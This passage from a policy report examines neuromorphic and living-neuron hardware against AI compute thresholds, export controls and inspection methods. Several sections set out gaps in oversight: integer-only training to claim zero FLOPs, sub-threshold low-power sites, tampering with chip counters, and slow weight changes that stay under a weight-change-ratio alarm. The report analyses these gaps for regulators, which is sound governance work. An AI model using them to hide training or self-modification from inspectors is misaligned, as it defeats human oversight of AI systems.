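Living cultures can reuse some learning too. Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with Living Neurons*, grew light-sensitive motor neurons from mouse stem cells on arrays of 128 electrodes and used them as a reservoir. Each input was one to ten flashes of light within 0.9 seconds, and a culture received 3,600 inputs over an hour. A computer fitted a readout to estimate the number of flashes from the neurons' firing rates. The most suitable type of culture averaged about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell sharply after one to two hours as the responses to different inputs became harder to tell apart. Adding a faint background light that pulsed once a second kept accuracy above 60 per cent for about six hours.

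The researchers then moved readouts from trained "expert" cultures to new "student" cultures of the same type. They gave the student a few inputs, calculated how to map its responses onto the expert's, and adjusted the expert's readout to match. They then kept refining the readout with the student's data. Within about ten minutes, it surpassed the best performance of a readout trained from scratch, and after an hour it was about 20 per cent ahead.

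The method could make it easier to replace a dying culture, but it doesn't refute Hinton. It moved only the readout, which was already a list of numbers on an ordinary computer, and whatever the expert's synapses had learned did not transfer. The task probably also helped, because ten flashes should cause more firing than one in almost any responsive culture, so a readout that mostly follows total activity would work in many of them.

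### How much data fits through 60 electrodes?

If each of the CL1's 60 working electrodes records once per millisecond whether it detected a spike, together they produce at most 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes, per second. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU reads its memory at 22 terabytes per second, almost 3 billion times as fast. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 4 gigabytes at four bits each. Rubin could read them in about 0.2 milliseconds, while sending them through the electrodes would take more than six days.

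The useful rate is much lower. The experiment by Kim and colleagues used 128 electrodes, but identifying which of ten inputs was given each second with 80 per cent accuracy conveys about 2 bits per second.

The comparison with a GPU's memory is unfair in one respect, because a culture's weights stay in the tissue and don't have to pass through the electrodes. Text also needs little bandwidth. Choosing one token out of 100,000 takes 17 bits, so 60,000 bits per second could in theory carry more than 3,000 tokens per second.

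The electrodes are a much bigger obstacle to training and to combining cultures. If each of a CL1's 200,000 neurons had 2,000 connections, a figure used for the brain, the culture would have 400 million synapses, which nobody could set or read through 60 electrodes. A network with a trillion connections would need 2,500 such units, and every signal between them would have to pass through each unit's 60 electrodes, whereas about 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain.

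### The installations in Melbourne and Singapore

Cortical Labs launched a prototype data centre in Melbourne in March 2026. NDTV reported a planned size of 120 CL1 units, and Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) said in October that all 120 were running.

The Singapore rack has 20 units. The National University of Singapore grows the cells, and the data centre company DayOne provides the infrastructure. The partners showed the rack to guests on 6 August, according to the university's medical school (NUS Medicine, 2026). DayOne plans to move the project into one of its commercial data centres and might expand it to 1,000 units, subject to technical tests and regulatory approval, but gives no date.

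IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives the rack's total as 16 million neurons, about as many as a frog's brain, but this figure assumes 800,000 per unit. At 200,000 per unit, the rack has 4 million, and even 1,000 units would hold only 200 million, about 0.2 per cent of the number in a human brain.

The partners still haven't published the performance tests they promised. Nexithon Technologies found none as late as October, so no one can say whether the rack can do any useful AI task better than a laptop.

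Few people use the machines so far. Cortical Labs counted about 40 owners and paying remote users, with 4,000 people on a waiting list, according to *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*, a December article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit.

### Keeping the cells alive

CL1 cultures last up to six months. FinalSpark's organoids lasted about 100 days on average in 2024, and the company has since reported a record of seven months on electrodes, up from three. It can store organoids for years, but only if they aren't connected to electrodes, and they can't compute in that state.

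A five-month training run like the one above would therefore take up almost the whole life of a culture, and its replacement would have to start the training again. If every culture lasted the full six months, a site with 1,000 units would need 2,000 new cultures a year, or five to six a day. Each culture also needs weeks to mature before use.

Besides the daily change of medium, each job in Melbourne takes about a week of preparation, according to Particle.news' *Cortical Labs Pilots Wetware Data Centers and Opens Cloud Access*. A GPU can switch to another customer's model within minutes.

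The cultures also differ even when researchers prepare them identically. Kim and colleagues sorted more than 500 of them by spontaneous activity. About 61 per cent belonged to the two types that did well at counting flashes. Most of the others fired in long bursts about ten seconds apart, too slow for inputs that changed every second. Scientific American noted that organoids have no standardised manufacturing process that could reduce such differences.

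A CL1 costs $35,000, and access to FinalSpark's organoids costs $1,000 a month, according to Agarwal. The 2,500 CL1s needed for a trillion connections would cost almost $90 million, not including the cost of replacing cultures or finding a way to train them.

### Uses that don't require large-scale training

**Low-power inference** is the most realistic use of the silicon and memristor designs, and Loihi 2 has already run a small language model. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) considers making large networks as fixed hardware, with the weights built into the device. This could save the energy used to fetch the weights from memory, but updating the model would mean replacing the hardware. Fixed hardware might therefore suit a hearing aid better than a chatbot that gets a new version every few months.

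**Sensors and robots** that run on batteries are a natural use for neuromorphic chips. Cortical Labs says users can plug cameras and actuators into a CL1, too. But its cultures took 6 to 12 seconds per move in the food search, and a robot would have to carry the cultures' life support. Living neurons make more sense in robots that move with living muscle. Kim and colleagues chose motor neurons partly because these cells naturally connect to muscle.

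Cortical Labs stresses learning from few examples more than any other advantage of neurons. Its founder, Hon Weng Chong, suggests using them where data is scarce and names drug discovery, humanoid robots, cybersecurity and fraud detection. Fraud detection is an odd choice, since banks have records of millions of transactions and need answers within a fraction of a second.

The evidence for this advantage comes from comparisons with untrained software. On the CBMM panel, Hinton pointed out that large language models, which start with a lot of knowledge, come much closer to a student's performance on a new task. A company with little data would therefore probably try a pretrained model first, and no published experiment shows a culture outperforming one.

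**Hybrids** combine neurons with ordinary AI. Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's laboratory at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln used a CL1 as a reservoir for playing Mario Kart. Yeni Akit reports that training the readout took minutes, while training the neurons to do the whole task could take days. As with Doom, the result reveals little about the neurons unless the same software does worse without them.

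Barros and colleagues propose a stricter definition of a hybrid, in which the cells and the AI must influence each other and both change as a result. They leave open whether such a system could do anything that neither part can do alone. Their most convincing example is an AI that chooses drugs and doses to test on an organoid grown as a model of a patient's disease. The organoid is useful there because it is living tissue that responds to drugs, which even a faster GPU couldn't do.

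### The growth of ordinary computing

Conventional hardware is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled roughly every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. Total installed computing power had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

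Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's Tensor Processing Units in the third quarter of 2026, or about six a minute. At that rate, Broadcom takes less than 25 minutes to ship 140 chips, which is the number of CL1s in Melbourne and Singapore combined. Expanding from 140 CL1s to more than 1,000 would be a large percentage increase, but it would add very little to the world's computing capacity. Bloomberg judged in March that the technology was years or decades away from challenging mainstream chips.

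Conventional AI hardware is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The energy per operation also fell about 17-fold from the A100, released in 2020, to Rubin, partly through lower precision. A rival device 17 times as efficient as the A100 at arithmetic would have lost that advantage if it didn't reach the market until 2026.

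## Would rules based on computing power still work?

Rules based on operation counts would still work for neuromorphic silicon, because engineers can count the operations in a digital model whichever chip runs it. The rules fit analogue grids less well and hardly fit living neurons, but neither kind of hardware comes near the scale that current thresholds cover. Very efficient hardware would cause more trouble for inspectors looking for large data centres and for governments trying to restrict chip sales.

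### Why regulators count computation

A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and a better training method may be just an idea in a published paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why hardware is easier to control: large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and the number of operations roughly indicates what a model can do.

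Governments can restrict access because few companies can make these chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. A handful of governments can therefore control most of the supply, although Ansari expects this concentration to weaken over time.

Training has also come to use enough power for outsiders to notice. According to Ansari, the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. The 100,000 H100s that could train a model like Grok 4 in five months would draw 70 megawatts, not counting servers and cooling. An electricity supplier would know about a site that large, and infrared satellite cameras can detect the heat from an undeclared one.

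A power meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms. Cloud companies have better information, because they record chip-hours, power and network traffic to bill their customers. Classifiers using such signals have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Another proposed signal, the share of instructions that are multiply-and-adds, would probably fail on a spiking chip, which mostly adds.

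Regulators mostly have to trust developers to report how much computing power they used in training. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check these figures.

### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs in total, according to guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOPs, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. To count as general-purpose, the model should also be able to generate language, or images or video from text, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

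One H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed would take about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOPs, so 10,000 of them would take about a month. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 50 times as much computation as that. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOPs, because the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months.

The threshold is only a presumption, and it can wrongly include or exclude a model. A developer can contest it with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the models the Act is aimed at. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel,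 according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*.

The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the amount of computation. The Commission can measure computation in FLOPs or infer it from other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training, so EU law already provides for a model whose FLOPs are hard to count.

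In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold and counts both integer and floating-point operations.

US export controls apply to chips, which they rate by "total processing performance" (TPP):

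TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-adds per second × bit length of the inputs

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers, it does twice as many operations per second, but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. A chip maker therefore can't lower the rating by switching to shorter numbers.

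The strictest category in the January 2025 text of the control list (Federal Register, 2025) covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased licence reviews for certain chips bound for China and Macau. Officials now review each of these applications on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse it.

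In November 2026, the same bureau extended the controls to computing power that customers rent remotely. A supplier now needs a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, Macau and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the bureau adds up the TPP of linked data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

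The rule can also cover chips already in place if the operator takes on new customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a major change, because the bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The law firm adds that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it this authority, which suggests that a court challenge is possible.

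Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These chips could do 10²⁵ operations in about 13 months at 40 per cent of their top speed. They would need only about 1 megawatt, including servers and cooling, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. A developer willing to wait that long could therefore already cross the EU threshold at a site whose power use would not stand out. Power use is a much better way to detect the training of models like Grok 4.

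### Do spiking chips escape the thresholds?

Kashif and colleagues argue that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic hardware, and that export controls may not cover it at all. They point out that lawmakers treat more computation as a sign of more capability and more risk, but a neuromorphic chip computes only when a spike arrives, so it can do a task with very few FLOPs.

Kashif and colleagues' main example, IBM's NorthPole, doesn't support their argument. NorthPole ran an ordinary language model with 3 billion fixed weights, which takes about 6 billion operations per token, two per weight, on either NorthPole or a GPU. They estimate from "synaptic events" that NorthPole needed about a hundred times fewer operations than an H100, but NorthPole has no spikes to count. The factor of 72.7 measures energy per token, not operations.

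NorthPole also can't train models, and the EU threshold applies to training. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training a model of this size on 4 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²² FLOPs, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. Running the finished model on a different chip doesn't change how much computation its training took. Kashif and colleagues cite the NorthPole paper to support their claim that neuromorphic systems learn continuously, but NorthPole doesn't.

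Some of the paper's legal examples were also out of date. Published in February 2026, the paper treats the 2023 US executive order as binding, more than a year after its revocation. It also cites the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls that the US government never enforced and formally withdrew in November 2026.

The EU's wording also has a narrower loophole, which involves integer arithmetic rather than spikes. The AI Act defines a FLOP as an operation on floating-point numbers, while NorthPole computes with integers. A developer who trained a model entirely with integers could argue that the training used zero FLOPs. The argument would probably fail because the Commission could designate the model anyway, but lawmakers could close the loophole by adding the words "integer or" before "floating-point", as California did.

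### Where the argument holds

Engineers can count spikes too, and chip makers already publish figures in synaptic operations per second. The table applies one convention, counting each synaptic event as two operations, to several systems described earlier.

| System | Operations per second | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of top speed | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 1 month |
| Hala Point, advertised speed | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 16 years |
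| Hala Point, synapses processed | 7.6 × 10¹⁴ | 420 years |
| Human brain, low estimate | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 230 years |
| 1,000 CL1s | 3.2 × 10¹² | 100,000 years |
| One 64 by 64 molecular grid, projected design | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 2 million years |

The row for the CL1s assumes that each cultured neuron has 2,000 connections and fires four times a second, like a neuron in the brain. These figures are very rough, but even a thousandfold error would leave the cultures a century away from the threshold.

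Estimates of the brain's computation support part of the argument. On the low estimate, a person's brain does about 9 × 10²³ operations in its first 20 years, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore become very capable without triggering the presumption of systemic risk. On the high estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per second, the brain would pass the threshold in four months, so a machine that matched it would trigger the presumption before it could do what a toddler can. A count of operations is useful only when engineers know roughly how much capability a given number of operations produces, and they know this only for the kinds of model they train today.

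Better training methods on GPUs already weaken the thresholds in the same way. Ansari lists distillation and fine-tuning among the ways to get a capable model without a large declared training run. For anyone worried about capable models below 10²⁵ FLOPs, software for ordinary chips is therefore a more immediate concern than new hardware.

Export controls are hard to apply to analogue grids. The US formula applies to "digital processing units" and needs a bit length, but a memristor's current has no bit length until a converter measures it. An official could use the converters' precision instead, which would give the projected molecular grid, with its 12-bit converters, a TPP of about 2.

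Event-driven chips have a related advantage, because the US and EU rules rate a chip that can skip zeros on full matrices and don't count the operations it skips. On Intel's advertised figures, a Loihi 2 chip would have a TPP of about 140, but only about 5 if we count just the synapses it actually processes. If a future chip got most of its useful speed from skipping operations, its rating would understate what it could do.

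### A 100-megawatt site shrinks to 1.4

If new hardware really used 72.7 times less energy, a training run that needs a 100-megawatt site today would need

100 ÷ 72.7 ≈ 1.4 megawatts

which is about as much as a thousand American homes use. An inspector who looked for large power connections would probably miss it. But this result depends on several assumptions, and NorthPole doesn't satisfy them.

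The hardware would have to be able to train models and keep its energy advantage over busy GPUs, because training keeps GPUs busy with large batches. NorthPole was only 8.8 times as energy-efficient as an H100 when the H100 served 16 requests instead of one, which would reduce a 100-megawatt GPU site to 11 megawatts. With the 8-billion-parameter model, NorthPole used about 1.4 times as much energy per token as an H100 serving 16 requests, so the site would need 140 megawatts.

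Memory is another obstacle. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer also stores corrections and running averages for each one. A model with a trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, or about 83,000 NorthPole chips at 192 megabytes each. At 42 watts per card, one copy of the model would draw 3.5 megawatts, more than twice the assumed total, even without extra copies to speed up training.

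The saving would also have to apply to everything on the site, including networking, storage and cooling, and the developer would have to keep the training run the same size. A company with a 100-megawatt connection and chips 72.7 times as efficient might prefer to do 72.7 times as much training. Inspectors would easily find that site, but if they estimated its computation from its power use, as some treaty proposals suggest, their estimate would be far too low.

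Finally, the developer would have to get the chips without anyone noticing. Tens of thousands of unusual processors leave a trail of orders, shipments and staff. Some governments are already combining these clues with power data. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

That trail is easier to hide if older factories can make the chips. NorthPole uses a 12-nanometre process, which doesn't require ASML's most advanced machines and which Chinese factories can roughly match. If chips like this could train large models, export controls would probably become much less effective well before counting operations became a problem. Cell cultures would be even harder to restrict this way, since the CL1's chip is a piece of glass with 64 electrodes.

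### What the law already names

Legal definitions are less tied to GPUs than critics suggest. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) say that biological or organic systems count as "machine-based" if they "provide computational capacity". Being machine-based is one of the seven elements of an AI system in the EU AI Act, so a device isn't excluded for using living cells. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

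A living-neuron processor would still have to meet the rest of the definition, including by working with some independence and inferring from its input how to produce an output. A culture that learned Pong from feedback would probably qualify, since the Commission describes reinforcement learning in much the same terms. The definition doesn't require learning after deployment, so a culture whose behaviour stayed fixed could qualify too. A developer might argue that a culture read by linear regression falls outside the definition, because the guidelines exclude some systems that only speed up or approximate such traditional methods.

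The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system doesn't depend on FLOPs. A processor made of living neurons that ranked job applicants would count as high-risk because of its use, however little it computed. The Act's FLOP thresholds matter only for general-purpose models, and no neuron culture has come close to being one. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and most experiments so far fall under that exemption.

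Export lists already include brain-inspired hardware. The *EU list of dual use items* (2025), which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, has an entry for "Neural network integrated circuits" that sets no minimum speed. The list doesn't define the term, and on a broad reading it could cover the AI circuits in many phones.

A separate entry covers "neural computers", described in the list as devices that mimic neurons and have hardware that can change the weights and number of connections based on earlier data. Loihi 2 fits this description well because it can learn on the chip. NorthPole fits poorly, though it would come under the other entry. A CL1 is harder to classify because its connections change with experience, but its neurons are alive, so it is odd to describe it as mimicking neurons.

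For fast digital chips, the same list sets a threshold of 6,000 TPP and counts integer operations. Its worked example wrongly gives 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second as enough to reach the threshold, but that is only 4,800 TPP. The drafters seem to have copied the example from the US rule, which has a lower limit. An updated list took effect on 20 November 2026 and added more types of integrated circuit, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

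The US export control list can cover chips it calls "neural processors" and "in-memory processors", but most neuromorphic chips fall outside the controls because they are slow. NorthPole's top speed gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of around 1,600, a tenth of an H100's, and its large area keeps its performance density near 2, well under the limits. Ansari warns that the controls can't stop a buyer from combining many slower chips. The new remote-access rule has the same gap, since it applies only when the data centre receives controlled items.

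A new chip design isn't exempt from export controls just because officials haven't seen it before. Under the January 2025 rule, manufacturers exporting logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre process or finer had to presume that the chips were controlled unless they had evidence to the contrary, such as a low transistor count. The November 2026 rule changed some of these presumptions.

### Other things to measure

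Kashif and colleagues propose that regulators require makers of chips for small devices to publish the energy their chips use per output on a standard benchmark. They also propose tracking how often a chip changes its own weights, which would be more useful for inspections than for setting a size limit.

Energy per output is useful to buyers but almost useless to regulators for judging risk. A chip that classifies a digit with very little energy is efficient and harmless. Energy per output also depends on how people use the hardware. In Verma's measurements, serving 64 requests at once instead of one cut an H100's energy per token 45-fold without changing what the model could do.

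The total energy used in training is a better measure, since it at least grows with the size of the run, but a limit based on it would need constant adjustment. On H100s, 10²⁵ FLOPs take about 4.9 gigawatt-hours for the GPUs alone. On NVIDIA's Rubin, a run that could use four-bit numbers throughout would need about 0.28 gigawatt-hours. Ordinary progress in GPUs would have made a fixed energy limit some 18 times looser for such a run, even without neuromorphic chips.

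Spending is easier to compare across different kinds of hardware than computing power. At $2 an hour for each H100, 10²⁵ FLOPs cost about $14 million. A limit in dollars would apply equally to a GPU cluster and a warehouse of cell cultures, and auditors already know how to check accounts. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that combined thresholds of $100 million and 10²⁶ operations, but the governor vetoed it.

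Companies could get around a limit on spending by shifting costs. A firm that owns its chips has no rental bill, and it could record much of the work as general research. As prices fall, the limit would also allow more computation each year, much as a limit on energy would. A spending limit would probably work best as a reason to ask questions, especially about a company that spends heavily on hardware that no one knows how to rate. A strict cap would be easier to evade and would restrict harmless but expensive work.

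Meters inside the chips could reduce the need to trust companies' own figures. H100s already count operations and data traffic, but engineers built these counters for debugging, and someone with firmware access could interfere with them. Ansari cites a design with 10,000 small security blocks per chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together the blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but developing such meters could take up to four years, and installing enough of them another four. On Loihi-type chips, meters could count synaptic operations instead. In a cell culture, a meter could count only the pulses and spikes at the electrodes.

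Capability tests measure what regulators care about most directly, and they don't require converting spikes or currents into FLOPs. A system that can help someone build a weapon is a concern whatever hardware it runs on. The EU AI Act already relies on capability tests in part, since high-impact capabilities are the legal basis for systemic risk and the FLOP count only creates a presumption that a model has them. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, by agreement with their developers.

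But developers can estimate FLOPs before training starts, whereas they can't test a system until it exists. Tests can also miss abilities that the testers didn't know how to bring out. Regulators also need to know that a system exists before they can have it tested. The EU's presumption sets a clear threshold above which developers must report a model, while designation below that threshold depends on the Commission or its scientific panel noticing the model. For unusual hardware, regulators could address this by asking developers to report any general-purpose model whose training computation they can't state in FLOPs.

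## Can a system that keeps learning in its own hardware be inspected?

Inspectors can examine a digital chip that keeps learning, because its weights are numbers in memory that they can copy, compare and restore. With an analogue device, they can do this only approximately. They can't save or restore the state of a culture of living neurons, so they would have to rely on records of the signals that go in and out.

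### What inspectors can do with a digital model

The three-input neuron from earlier has weights of 0.4, −0.6 and 0.3, and for the inputs 1, 0.5 and 2 it gives 0.7. An inspector can save the neuron by copying its three weights to a file, and can rerun it on the same inputs to check that it gives 0.7 again. The inspector can also read its internal activity, which is the products 0.4, −0.3 and 0.6 that add up to the answer. If further training changes the weights to 0.43, −0.585 and 0.36, the inspector can compare the two versions and list every change. Loading the old file restores the earlier state.

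All of this also works on a model with billions of weights. It is especially useful after an accident, because investigators can restore the model to the state it was in, repeat the input that caused the trouble, and change one thing at a time. Exact reruns take some care because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so investigators have to reuse the same random numbers. GPUs also sometimes add numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits of a result.

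| | Chip with fixed weights (NorthPole) | Digital chip that learns (Loihi 2) | Analogue memristor grid | Neural culture (CL1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save | Yes, the weights are a file | Yes, but the copy goes out of date as the chip learns | Roughly, because measuring each conductance adds error | No, electrodes can't measure synapse strengths |
| Rerun on the same input | Yes | Yes, from a saved state and with the same random numbers | Nearly, apart from electrical noise and drift | No, the cells vary and every test can change them |
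| Compare versions | Yes, weight by weight | Yes, weight by weight | Only where changes are larger than the error | Only by comparing behaviour |
| Read internal activity | Yes, if necessary by running the file on another computer | Yes, though reading takes time | Yes, as currents at the edge of the grid | Only spikes close to an electrode |
| Restore an earlier state | Yes, by reloading the file | Yes, by writing the old weights back | Roughly, because writing adds error too | No |

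### Reading Loihi 2's learned weights

An experiment by a team that included Intel researchers suggests that neuromorphic chips need not bring "the end of inspectable weights", as Kashif and colleagues claim. They argue that weight changes on such chips are inherently difficult to record, freeze or reproduce, which makes audit and certification obsolete.

In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) taught a Loihi 2 chip to recognise 40 kinds of object from video clips. A GPU first turned each frame into 1,280 numbers. The chip compared these with stored examples, each held in one neuron's weights. If no example matched closely enough, or the best match had the wrong label, the chip copied the new numbers into the weights of an unused neuron. Each step took 0.33 milliseconds and 0.05 millijoules, not counting the GPU's work. The same basic method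 used 183 times as much energy on a small NVIDIA GPU, which explains the interest in learning on the chip.

The chip stores its learned weights in memory as ordinary 8-bit numbers. Hajizada and colleagues considered having the chip's small embedded processors read, rescale and rewrite a neuron's weights after every update. They rejected this because it would interrupt the rest of the chip and add delay, not because the processors couldn't do it.

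Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* fits this account. It lists configuration, management and monitoring among the embedded processors' tasks. It also explains that neurons on Loihi 2 can transmit their state while they run, whereas engineers had to pause the first Loihi to query its neurons. This feature doesn't cover the neurons' weights, and the document doesn't describe a command for exporting them. In Intel's *Spike-timing Dependent Plasticity (STDP)*, a tutorial for the chip's programming tools, a monitor records a learned weight at each of 200 time steps. But the tutorial uses a software model of the learning circuits, so it can't show how quickly a real chip would deliver the same data.

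Reading the weights is therefore possible but takes time. The object-recognition network has 384,000 trainable weights (1,280 × 300), which take up 384 kilobytes. Copying them over a 1-gigabit Ethernet link, the slowest that Intel lists, would take at least 3 milliseconds. Doing this after every step would make the system about ten times slower. Real transfers can take much longer than the time calculated from the link speed. In *Unsupervised Sparse Coding-based Spiking Neural Network for Real-time Spike Sorting* (2025), sending one short signal to a Loihi 2 and reading the answer took 117.5 milliseconds on average.

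But an inspector rarely needs a copy of every step. Even if a copy took a second, making one every hour would use only 0.03 per cent of the chip's time. Storage isn't a problem either, because a Loihi 2 has at most 16 megabytes of memory for synapses.

Recording the inputs would take even less storage. Hajizada and colleagues fixed the random numbers in their system, so the same sequence of images always produces exactly the same weights. An inspector who had the starting weights, the 1,280 numbers for each image and the labels could recreate any later state. At 30 frames a second, this log would grow by about 3.3 gigabytes a day.

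Future systems may be harder to inspect. In this experiment, each weight changed once and then stayed fixed, because the current software doesn't support further changes on the chip. A version that keeps adjusting its weights has run only in simulation. It rounds numbers up or down at random, so a replay would have to reproduce those random choices too.

Licences are another obstacle to inspection. Intel owns the software that runs the chip, and the researchers couldn't publish their chip code or raw measurements. An outside inspector would need Intel's cooperation or a law requiring it.

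Kashif and colleagues make a stronger argument about certification. A test result applies to the weights at the time of the test, and a chip that learns may behave differently a week later. The EU AI Act already partly addresses this by letting the provider of a high-risk system set out in advance how the system will change as it learns. Those changes don't require a new assessment, but somebody still has to check that the system stays within what the provider described.

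### The weight-change ratio

Kashif and colleagues propose a running measure that could help with such checks:

weight-change ratio = weights changed in a time window ÷ all weights

If 20 out of 1,000 weights change during a window of 100 inferences, the ratio of changed weights to total weights is 2 per cent. A low, steady ratio suggests a mostly frozen model. A sudden jump could mean that the device is adapting to something new or that somebody has tampered with it. Regulators could require a device to slow down or isolate itself when the ratio passes a limit, and the company would not have to hand over its weights.

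In the Loihi 2 experiment, storing a new example changes about 564 of the 384,000 weights, or 0.15 per cent. This can be enough to add a new category of object. The table compares this change with two changes to the three-input neuron and one that involves no weights.

| Change | Weights changed | Ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 stores one new example | About 564 of 384,000 | 0.15% | The chip may recognise a new kind of object |
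| All three weights of the small neuron rise by 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 100% | Output goes from 0.700 to 0.704 |
| The small neuron's −0.6 becomes 0.6 | 1 of 3 | 33% | Output goes from 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Somebody swaps two labels on the computer attached to Loihi 2 | 0 of 384,000 | 0% | The system calls every cup a bottle |

The ratio leaves out the size of each change, so the harmless change to the small neuron scores three times as high as the serious one. It also leaves out what the change means. A security camera that learned to recognise a new chair would show the same ratio as one that learned to let a particular stranger in. The label swap doesn't show up at all, because the list that matches neurons to names is on an ordinary computer.

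Slow changes can also go undetected. With a limit of 1 per cent per window, the Loihi 2 system could store six new examples in every window without setting off an alarm. After 50 windows, it would have filled all 300 of its neurons. An inspector would therefore need to track the total change since the last full test as well as the change in each window.

Counting the changes may also be difficult. The proposal relies on a one-bit flag that signals each update to a synapse. Kashif and colleagues say many neuromorphic chips have such a flag, but Intel's description of Loihi 2 doesn't mention one. In each learning phase, Loihi 2's circuits go through all 384,000 weights, although most stay the same. The flag would have to be set only when a weight changed, because the ratio would always be 100 per cent if it were set every time the rule ran. Regulators would also have to define "all weights",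 because a company could lower its ratio by adding a large frozen network to the same chip.

The measure would work best on devices that aren't supposed to learn after sale, since any ratio above zero would be a warning. On other devices, a jump in the ratio could prompt the inspector to save a copy and rerun a fixed set of test inputs.

### Measuring an analogue device

An inspector could read the weights of a memristor grid quickly by applying a voltage to one row at a time and measuring the current in every column. A 64 by 64 grid would need 64 passes, which would take about 3 microseconds at the 20 million passes a second projected for the molecular grid from Bangalore.

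Precision is a bigger problem. Suppose a column's 12-bit converter has to cover the combined current of 64 memristors. It divides that range into 4,096 steps, and a single memristor's current spans only 64 of them. The inspector could then tell apart only about 64 of a memristor's 16,520 levels, unless the circuit amplified the current for the readout.

Writing the weights back adds further error. Restoring a grid's own old settings should still work better than copying them to another grid, because copying would also raise Hinton's problem of mortal computation, in which weights learned on one piece of hardware may not work on another.

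### Thousands of cells per electrode

A CL1 has 60 working electrodes, which means about 3,300 neurons per electrode in a culture of 200,000, or about 13,300 if the culture has the 800,000 that Schottlender and colleagues describe. An electrode typically picks up clear spikes only from cells within about 50 micrometres. Sixty circles of that radius cover about 0.5 square millimetres of the array's 8, so if the cells are evenly spread, about 94 per cent of them are out of range. Each circle would still contain around 200 neurons in the smaller culture, which makes it hard to tell which one fired.

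The recordings are also difficult to interpret. Hogan and colleagues point out that the signal depends on the cells' maturity, their distance from the electrode and the material in between. A signal can therefore weaken because a cell has moved, even if its firing hasn't changed. A denser array would record more spikes, but the inspector would still have to infer synapse strengths from them.

Inspectors can't make up for this by repeating tests under identical conditions. The CL1 can repeat its pulses almost exactly, but the cells' response varies. Zhou and colleagues describe the response as partly random, and it also depends on the culture's earlier activity, including its last response and any feedback it received. Cultures change even without stimulation. The researchers could restart their food-search game with the food in the same places, but they couldn't return the cells to their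 earlier state.

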